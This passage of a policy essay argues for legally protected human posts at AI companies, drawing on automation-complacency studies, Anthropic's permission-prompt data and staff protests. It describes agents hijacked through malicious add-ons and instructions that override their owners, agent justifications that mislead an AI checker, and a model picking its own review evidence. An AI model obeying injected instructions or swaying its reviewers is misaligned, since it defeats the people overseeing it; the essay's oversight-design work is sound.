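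Agents that hold their own credentials are riskier because someone else may be steering them. FDD (2026), an American think tank, reports that a security firm found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in an online marketplace for agents. Attackers can also feed an agent instructions that override its owner's. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned models.

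A rule that only counts credentials would not ensure two-person control. If an engineer approves a request filed by their own agent, the system records two credentials, but only one person has been involved. A better rule would treat an agent's request as its owner's and require approval from another person. Two agents that run on the same model are also a weak check on each other, because an instruction that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

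An AI approver might still be better than a tired employee at catching thieves and careless mistakes. It could compare every request with the company's test schedule at any hour, and a company could reasonably add it as an extra check. But if the rule is meant to limit the company's leaders, the second approver has to be human, because the leaders could retrain an AI. That person also has to see the original request as well as any AI summary of it.

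### Emergency access

Requiring two people can be dangerous when someone has to act immediately. Under the government guidance reproduced in the draft level 5 standard, organisations should consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response. At an AI company, most emergencies call for stopping a model, and one person or an automatic alarm should be able to do that alone. The harder case is when the servers that hold the weights develop a fault and the company can reach only one key-holder.

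A company could let that person in alone if the system immediately alerted every other key-holder and ended the access within an hour, and if someone outside the team reviewed each use. If staff used solo access every week, it would have become the normal procedure. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls.

The nuclear rules define emergencies narrowly. The US Air Force lets people depart from two-person control when there is an immediate threat to someone's safety or to a weapon's security, and states that exercises do not count as emergencies. A product deadline at an AI company should not count either. Under the Department of Defense manual, nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency.

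An AI company could set a similar limit by allowing one person alone to disconnect or repair a server in an emergency, but never to send a copy of the weights elsewhere. A fire might then destroy weights that a quick transfer could have saved. The company can guard against that by storing an encrypted back-up at a second site and requiring two people to open it.

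## What a person in a required post can notice

A key-holder or release approver has to notice a problem before they can stop it. On most days there will be no problem to notice, because AI systems are usually right and most requests are honest. More than seventy years of psychological research has mostly found that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and recent tests with AI agents suggest the same. Several remedies may reduce inattention, but there is little evidence that they help someone who knows less than the system under review.

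### Watching a machine that is usually right

Engineers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. One of the leftover tasks is to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive for only about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

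A traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a regular log. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An AI law that required approvers to initial every test result could fail in the same way.

Busy people, as well as bored ones, check a system less carefully when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. Forty people ran a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every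 ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

When the participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. That supports giving approvers no other duties during a review, as the NRC does for the person who supervises changes to a reactor core. But each session lasted only half an hour, and an experiment has to include enough failures to measure how often people catch them. The result can't show that an approver with no other work would stay alert through a year of reward changes that had nothing wrong with them.

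### Wrong advice and a second pair of eyes

An automated aid can give bad advice as well as miss a fault. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how people cope with both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

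Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at a little over 80% when it was 94%.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for the unaided students. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed. The aid was worth using if all mistakes were equally harmful, but if missing one of its failures did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without it. At an AI company, missing a failure could do far more harm than that, because anyone trying to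 slip a harmful change through would design it to get past the AI reviewer.

In Skitka's experiment, 48 pairs of students did no better at catching unannounced events than 48 students working alone. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments, while one also flew and the other did multiplication problems to stand in for a co-pilot's other work. Across all conditions, crews of one or two missed an average of 1.85 of the six events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, together they would miss only about 10%. A gain that large would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of 96 crews.

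A companion study by Mosier and colleagues at NASA found the same kinds of errors in two-person crews of pilots, but it included no lone pilots for comparison. A second person may add much less to catching mistakes than a simple calculation suggests, though neither result weakens the case for a second key-holder as a guard against theft. The two people watch the same aid, and earlier research that Skitka reviews found that people who share a task often put in less effort. Separate verification, as in the European rule for biometric matches, at least guards against this loss of effort.

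Skitka also tried cheaper remedies on the same students. Telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Only training that explained these errors in advance helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

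### Whether people lose the skill

An operator usually has to take over from an automatic system when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation, but an operator who has only been watching will have less skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The engineers who now review code from AI agents are in a similar position to those first operators, because they learned to judge code by writing it.

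The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

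The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

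*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. It points out that the Polish study compared two short periods in one country, so the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain the drop.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their access to an AI tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool and showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

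The Norwegian trial is the better designed of the two, because its comparison was planned in advance and each doctor was measured in all three phases. Polyps under five millimetres were not counted, so doctors could have become worse at spotting them without any change in the results. It is still uncertain whether AI assistance erodes this skill.

However, the endoscopists in both countries still operated the camera and watched the screen themselves. The OpenAI researchers who no longer attend office hours for broken experiments have handed over all of the repair work. They get less practice than the endoscopists did, and neither study lets us predict how fast their skill will fade.

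### After fifty prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93% and describes how "approval fatigue" leads people to stop reading what they approve.

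If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of all commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are approving commands without checking them. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

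The published counts also show how the two checks overlapped:

| | AI check blocked it | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Used together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The AI check alone would have stopped 89.0%, so the human testers added almost nothing. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the AI missed, which were the ones the company would have most needed them to catch. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16.

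There are reasons to expect a post-holder to do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke. An approver whose job is to examine a few reward changes a day has more time and more at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with the AI check. Even so, the catch rate would have to rise well above 13.6% before human approval of individual commands became a serious safeguard.

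Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experience with an agent seems to make people less inclined to check it. A legal duty could stop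 a post-holder from switching off permission requests, but that person could still approve them without reading them.

### Seven minutes or 43 seconds

Even alert reviewers need enough time to examine each item. Suppose an AI company has 20 reviewers who can each spend six hours a day examining what its agents produce, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If the agents produce 1,000 items a day, each item gets 7.2 minutes. At 10,000 items, each gets 43 seconds. If two people have to review every item separately, each reviewer has 3.6 minutes per item at the lower volume and 22 seconds at the higher one. To have one reviewer spend 7.2 minutes on each of 10,000 items, the company would need 200 reviewers.

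It could instead examine a random tenth of the 10,000 items for 7.2 minutes each. Suppose a careful look catches half of all faults. A fault that occurs once then has a 5% chance of discovery. If an agent repeats the fault in 20 items, the chance that reviewers catch it at least once is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

Sampling can therefore expose an agent's bad habits, but it is nearly useless against a single improper copy of the weights.

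Another option is to let an AI system decide which items people see. Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of its AI check, which worked in two stages. A quick filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower stage then rechecked the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so these rates are rough.

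If the company's 10,000 items behaved like those actions and nearly all were harmless, the quick filter alone would send reviewers about 850 a day, and they would have 8.5 minutes for each. The full system would send about 40, and they would have three hours for each. A company trying to save on reviewers would choose the full system and miss about two and a half times as many dangerous actions as it would with the quick filter. The quick filter seems better suited to human review, although nearly all of its 850 alarms would be false and the reviewers would again be watching for something rare. With either system, people would never see the faults it failed to flag.

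### Oversight on paper

Governments faced this problem before AI companies did, because public agencies use algorithms to help decide matters such as bail and welfare claims. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, since an agency can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is sound.

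A staffing minimum could do the same kind of harm. If a regulator allowed a riskier model because two qualified people had approved it, but those people would have missed most faults, the public would be less safe than with a stricter regulator and no approvers. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before going ahead. An AI law could borrow the evidence requirement by making a company show, perhaps with planted test cases, that its approvers catch faults under their normal workload before it cites their signatures as proof of safety.

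### What might help

The simplest remedy is to ask people for fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task before it begins, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. People evidently think about plans, but they may reject one because it would build the wrong thing, and spotting that takes no skill at recognising danger. Anthropic does not report how often users noticed a harmful step in a plan.

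Grouping small changes into one large decision can also hide small faults. A company could gather a week's reward changes into one proposal and give its approvers a full day to study it. They would probably understand the purpose of the changes better than if they saw them one at a time, but they might still overlook one bad batch of training examples among 200. Starting a run, restarting it and releasing a model are already large decisions, so grouping matters most for changes to data and rewards, where the harmful detail may be very small.

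Approvers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. For a reward change, an approver would read the proposal and the raw test results, then write down a provisional verdict before opening the AI's summary. If the two differed, the approver would have to explain the final decision. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying it as a protection against skill loss. Skitka's experiment offers indirect but encouraging support. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the events that aided students often overlooked, so people who have to look for themselves can notice a great deal.

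The drawback is the extra work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made their own decisions and then had to check the computer's too. An approver with five decisions a day could do both, but one with 43 seconds per item could not.

Regular hands-on work has better support as a cure for complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that the psychological literature treats it as well established that returning control to the operator at intervals can prevent complacency, and offers a theory of why. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Some operators wanted more manual control than that, and at one automated plant managers had to be present during the night shift to stop them from switching the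 process to manual.

Nuclear operators must work regular shifts to keep their licences active, and post-holders at an AI company could similarly run small experiments by hand to stay in practice. This should help them recognise a suspicious result. It would help less once the agents used methods that no one at the company had worked with, because there would be no manual version to practise.

The least certain remedy is to have AI tools explain their outputs. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the ideas worth studying, but an explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed its AI check. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's account of why an action is safe, because that account might lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results its tools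 returned, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The same justifications could mislead a tired person just as easily.

Explanations are more useful when people can check them. If an AI reviewer reports that line 214 sends data to an outside address, an engineer can read the line and see, but a report that a new reward is "consistent with the safety policy" gives the engineer only the reviewer's opinion. A rule could require AI reviewers to include something a person can check with every finding, and could bar the agent that made the change from writing the summary. This would help with the problems the reviewer reports, but not with those it misses.

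### Checking a system that knows more

These experiments only tested cases in which people could have found the right answer themselves by looking carefully. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, the endoscopists had trained for years to recognise adenomas, and the command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous. When people failed, it was mostly because they didn't look or didn't trust what they saw.

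Bainbridge pointed out that a company that uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough has no good way to decide which to believe when a person and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called checking such a computer an impossible task for the person, who can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable in general. To follow the decisions in detail, the person would need the computer to use methods and a pace that people can follow, even if other methods were more efficient. For an AI company, that would mean slowing its agents down and restricting how they work, at least on the changes that need approval. No company competing with rivals would do that for long unless the law made them do the same.

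A person in a required post will probably miss a subtle error in a training method, which may be beyond anyone but another AI system. Many signs of abuse are much easier to notice. A key-holder can see that a copy of the weights is going to an address outside the company. A release approver can see that a required test is missing, or that the model under review selected its own evidence. An engineer asked to make a model keep secrets for the chief executive can see what the request means without understanding every detail of how the model works.

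People can catch these things only if the instructions reach them instead of going straight to an AI agent. Access to the original instructions therefore matters at least as much as skill in judging the finished work.

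## What a person in a required post can refuse

Recognising an improper order does not stop it. Suppose a release approver finds that the model under review picked its own evidence, and refuses to sign. The release stops only if all of these conditions hold:

- The company cannot lawfully release the model without this approval.
- The chief executive cannot quickly find someone else to give it.
- The approver has seen the facts for themselves, and not just a summary from whoever wants the release.
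- The company cannot dismiss or punish the approver for refusing.

If the law doesn't require the person's approval, their refusal is only advice that the company can override, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. If the chief executive can appoint a replacement the same day, a refusal causes only a short delay. An approver who doesn't have the facts can't defend the decision to anyone else, and one who could lose a well-paid job has a strong reason to sign.

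Employees with no formal veto have also refused to go along with their leaders. Some succeeded because there were many of them or because their skills were hard to replace. The cases below show how much numbers, skills and legal position each helped those who refused.

### Two refusals in one evening

On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Cox had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. The order then went to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, who also refused and left office. Solicitor General Robert Bork, third in line, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening.

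Richardson's leverage came from his legal position. Under the Justice Department's rules, only the attorney general could dismiss Cox, and only for "extraordinary improprieties". Richardson also knew all the relevant facts. But anyone serving as attorney general could give Nixon the consent he needed, and within hours Nixon had turned to two more candidates in the line of succession.

The refusals did not save Cox's job, but they helped end Nixon's presidency. The public reaction was so fierce that Nixon agreed three days later to hand over the recordings. The next special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, was better protected, because Nixon had to promise not to remove him without a consensus among leading members of Congress. In mid-November a federal judge ruled that Cox's dismissal had been illegal. Nixon resigned the following August.

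All of this depended on the press and Congress learning of the refusals the same night. If an engineer at an AI company refuses an order and then leaves under a confidentiality agreement, the refusal may prompt no response.

### When almost everyone threatened to leave

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned to the job on Wednesday.

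The staff had leverage because 97% of them signed the letter and nobody could have quickly hired 700 comparable people. They could also leave for Microsoft, which had assured all of them of positions, according to their letter as quoted by Gulf News. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were pushing for Altman's return too. The directors lost even though they had the legal authority to dismiss their chief executive.

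The threat may have been partly a bluff. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, where they would have given up equity and other benefits, and that some felt pressure to sign. The board could not safely test whether employees would leave, because a company that loses even half of its researchers may not recover.

These employees used their power to bring back Altman, the chief executive the board was meant to restrain. A law that relied on mass resignations as its safeguard would sometimes protect the leader it was supposed to limit.

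Mass resignations, like the strikes that Forethought discusses, put little pressure on a company once AI can replace its staff. If AI agents could have continued OpenAI's research in 2023, the board might have let the staff leave.

### Google's two Pentagon contracts

In 2017 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI to analyse drone footage for a programme called Project Maven. The following April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* gives higher counts of more than 6,400 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On 1 June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I.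 Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Google's parent company, Alphabet, then employed about 85,000 people, so 5% to 8% of them had signed. That was a far smaller share than at OpenAI, but the protesters were asking for much less. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, although The Intercept (2018) revealed that the executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was well under 1% of Alphabet's revenue. The protesters were numerous and had scarce skills, but they had no legal power to stop the work, and Google planned to honour the remaining nine months of the contract.

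Eight years later a similar protest failed. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it was proud to work with the military and would continue.

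Current and former employees told Nolan why their position had weakened. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and companies had begun to think that AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. It had also said so little about the new contract that many staff did not know it existed. Google's competitors OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would also have affected the Pentagon less.

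Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter that year urging both companies to resist the Pentagon's demands, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies still made deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI's staff and customers did win a partial concession when Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

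One scientist at Google DeepMind spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal. A few engineers whom Google could hardly replace might achieve more than a long petition, so the scientist approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure would have badly hurt the company. Google signed the deal anyway. Skilled people have leverage only if they are willing to use it, and people at the top of a company usually have many reasons to stay.

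The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A resignation can draw attention to a contract, but it also removes an objector from the company. If Liguori had held a required post, the law would have needed to keep the operation blocked after the resignation. Otherwise, a company could get rid of a veto by making its holder miserable enough to leave.

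### A letter that the bosses signed

The largest joint action by AI company staff so far is the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers neither threatened to stop work nor asked their own companies to slow down.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial online copy of the list, shows 1,134 signers on 28 July. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Across the whole list, 267 signers stayed anonymous. The total later passed 1,300, by IFP's count. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI then endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

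These people were numerous and skilled, but the government they addressed did not depend on their labour as their employers did. In September, President Trump called the warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that month that Congress was still divided and inactive. By December, Congress had several bills on frontier AI but had passed none.

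Amodei published two plans for slowing down, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run and adopted its 14-day wait. These steps are hard to attribute to the letter, because the executives who took them had signed it and might have acted without it. According to experts interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would move ahead.

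Similarly, an individual engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous training run may expect a colleague, a rival company or an AI agent to do the work instead. But if the engineer holds a required post, the run can't start without their consent, however many others are willing to help.

### Five posts and three candidates

How much the consent is worth depends heavily on replacement. Suppose a chief executive gives a wrongful order that every post-holder must approve, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. One post-holder whom the executive cannot replace blocks the order 30% of the time. Five such people, deciding independently, block it much more often:

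1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

Now suppose the executive can replace anyone who refuses and may try up to three candidates for each post. A post blocks the order only if all three refuse, which happens 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%, of the time. With five posts, the chance of blocking the order is

1 − 0.973<sup>5</sup> ≈ 13%

| Chance of blocking the order | No replacement | Two candidates per post | Three candidates per post |
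|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Two posts | 51% | 17% | 5% |
| Five posts | 83% | 38% | 13% |

It would take 13 posts that the executive can refill twice to match one protected post, and about 65 to match five. A legislator who has to choose between adding posts and better protecting a few should therefore choose the protection.

The 30% is only an illustration. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, 14 of 40 participants (35%) refused to continue to the highest level of what they believed were electric shocks. But the participants were strangers in a laboratory with no careers at stake. An engineer might be more likely to refuse an obviously wrong order, such as a request to hide a secret loyalty in a model, and less likely to refuse one that a lawyer had called acceptable.

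Real refusals are not independent either. At one extreme, all candidates might judge every order the same way, refusing the same 30% and approving the rest. Five posts would then block no more orders than one, but the executive would also gain nothing by replacing people. Shared standards, such as a professional code that everyone in these posts has to follow, could make replacement less useful in this way. They would work best if they also led people to refuse more than 30% of orders.

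A more serious problem is that the chief executive may choose the post-holders. If careful hiring cuts each person's chance of refusing a wrongful order from 30% to 5%, five people whom nobody can dismiss will block the order only 23% of the time, so the executive has removed most of the safeguard without dismissing anyone. A rule against dismissal does little unless someone other than the chief executive also has a say in appointments.

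Replacing people who refuse an order leaves evidence that a law could use. With five posts, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the original holders would refuse a wrongful order, whatever the executive does afterwards. If the law also required the executive to put the order to all five, and the company to report each refusal to a regulator within a day, the regulator would hear about 83% of wrongful orders, including many that later went ahead. The reports would make refusals known outside the company, as newspapers did for those of Richardson and Ruckelshaus.

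### A captain's authority

Aviation offers a model for the power to refuse. Under section 91.3 of the US flight rules, the pilot in command, or captain, is "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The captain decides whether to fly, even if an airline manager wants the flight to leave on time. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may also break the other flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks.

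The rule is short and covers situations that no list could anticipate. It also gives the captain both authority and direct responsibility for what happens. An AI law could similarly give the named approver final authority to refuse a training run, regardless of the company's internal policies.

However, section 91.3 gives captains no job security. An airline can look for another captain, although a separate federal law from 2000 forbids it to punish employees for reporting safety violations. Captains also have two advantages over a person who approves AI releases. An airline cannot send a replacement to an aircraft already in flight, whereas an AI company may have weeks to find a more agreeable approver. Captains also have a personal reason to refuse, because they share the danger if they give in, while an approver would not be in the same immediate danger if a model failed.

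### An officer whom the company can't dismiss for doing the job

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal information. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. But the officer only advises and monitors, so the organisation can go ahead with a project that the officer opposes.

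Evidence on how well the protection works is mixed. Twenty-five European authorities questioned organisations and their data protection officers in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most of the officers who answered said they received no instructions on how to do their work. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, had conflicting duties, or did not report to top management. The results are mostly people's accounts of their own jobs, and they don't show how often an officer's objection changed what a company did.

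The EU rule in Article 38(3) prohibits companies from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but a company can give a different reason, such as restructuring. In 2018 the German engineering company Leistritz gave its officer notice, saying it was restructuring and moving the work to an outside provider. German law is stricter and requires a serious cause to dismiss an officer whom the company had to appoint. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could keep this rule as long as companies could still remove officers who were no longer fit for the work, and the German courts held the dismissal invalid.

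Because AI companies are automating their own work, they will almost always have a restructuring to cite as the reason for removing someone. An approver who blocked a reward change in March could lose the post in April because the company says an AI reviewer has taken over the team's duties. The stricter German rule is therefore the better one to copy. Lawmakers could add that only the regulator may abolish a required post.

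A company can also punish a post-holder through pay. Until journalists exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the equity of departing employees who did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Equity can make up most of a researcher's wealth. A law could let a post-holder's shares keep vesting on schedule after any dismissal, and require the company to pay their salary until a court decides whether the dismissal was lawful.

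IFP recommends that Congress pass a law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. That would help people who report an order, but it would not prevent the order from being carried out. Someone who refuses an order needs authority like a captain's and at least as much protection as a German data protection officer has, and no current rule for AI companies provides both.

### Who chose these people?

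Each protection that makes a refusal effective also makes the person who refuses harder to hold to account. No voter or shareholder chose this person, and the chief executive cannot overrule, replace or dismiss them. They might block a good decision because they are too cautious, hold a grudge or have taken a bribe from a competitor. They might also trade their approval for a promotion.

OpenAI's board in 2023 is a warning against using a lawful power without explaining why. A few directors fired Sam Altman, gave only a vague statement of their reasons, and lost the support of nearly everyone who worked at the company. Whether or not they were right about Altman, hardly anyone outside the boardroom could judge their reasons.

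The Google protests raise a different form of the objection. Many people would agree with the engineers about military AI, but others would say elected officials should decide, within the law, how an army uses technology. If five engineers at each company could veto any contract, they would have power over defence policy that no legislature meant to give them.

The power to refuse can also block good decisions. Suppose the five protected post-holders from the earlier example, who each refuse 30% of wrongful orders, also each refuse 5% of good ones by mistake. Together they would block 23% of the company's good decisions. Some of those might be safety improvements, such as a reward change that makes a model more honest.

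One remedy is to require two refusals to block an order. Another is to let any one person block it, but give the company a quick appeal to an outside panel. In the last row of the table, the panel is assumed to uphold 90% of justified refusals and overturn 80% of mistaken ones.

| Rule for five protected posts | Wrongful orders blocked | Good decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal is enough | 83% | 23% |
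| Two refusals are needed | 47% | 2% |
| One refusal is enough, with an appeal | 75% | 5% |

The appeal looks best on these numbers because it keeps most of the protection and removes most of the mistakes. It would need a panel that understands the work and is independent of the company. The panel would also have to rule quickly, perhaps within three days, because a post-holder who could delay a release for months would have nearly as much power as one who could forbid it. The operation would stay blocked during the appeal, because ruling against a release does little good once the weights are public.

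### Narrow grounds

Lawmakers could also limit the reasons for which a post-holder may refuse. A list might cover easily noticed signs of abuse, such as a missing safety test, and any instruction to hide a model's behaviour from users or the authorities. It would leave out the company's choice of customers, prices and lawful government contracts. Post-holders could still protest against those decisions as employees, but they could not veto them.

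Narrow grounds for refusal make abuse easier to spot, because the post-holder has to write down which ground applies and why. But a list won't cover every valid concern. The testers who found GPT-4o's behaviour slightly off in 2025 were right, but they probably could not have matched their unease to a legal category. A law could allow a short pause of, say, two days based on a written concern alone, and require one of the listed grounds for anything longer.

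Post-holders should also be able to veto starting, copying or releasing something, but not shutting down or withdrawing a model. A mistaken veto would then usually waste time and money without making the company's existing models more dangerous. The exception is a veto that blocks a repair to a harmful model already in use, but even then the company could switch that model off while it appealed.

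### Public appointment

To address the objection that nobody chose the post-holders, the government could appoint some of them. The chief executive could then neither select loyal candidates for those posts nor threaten the appointees' careers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that overseers inside a company need this kind of backing. Bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects a company to capture overseers who lack such backing, partly through pay, since an overseer who sits beside equally skilled colleagues on five times the salary will eventually apply to join them.

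But public appointees also have a leader, who may want something improper too. Cox was a public appointee, and the threat to Cox's job came from the president. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, described a milder example. Officials at the federal centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

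The government has already used something close to a veto over AI models. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A public appointee with a veto could make such interventions easier, unless the law limited the grounds for a veto and let the company appeal to a court.

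It seems safer to split the posts, as with the two separate groups of key-holders for model weights. If a release needed the consent of both a protected employee and a public appointee with a fixed term, neither a chief executive nor a president could push it through by controlling one of them. Two people, rather than one, could then block a good decision, so both would have to give written reasons and face the same appeal.

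## Who is blamed when a required human fails

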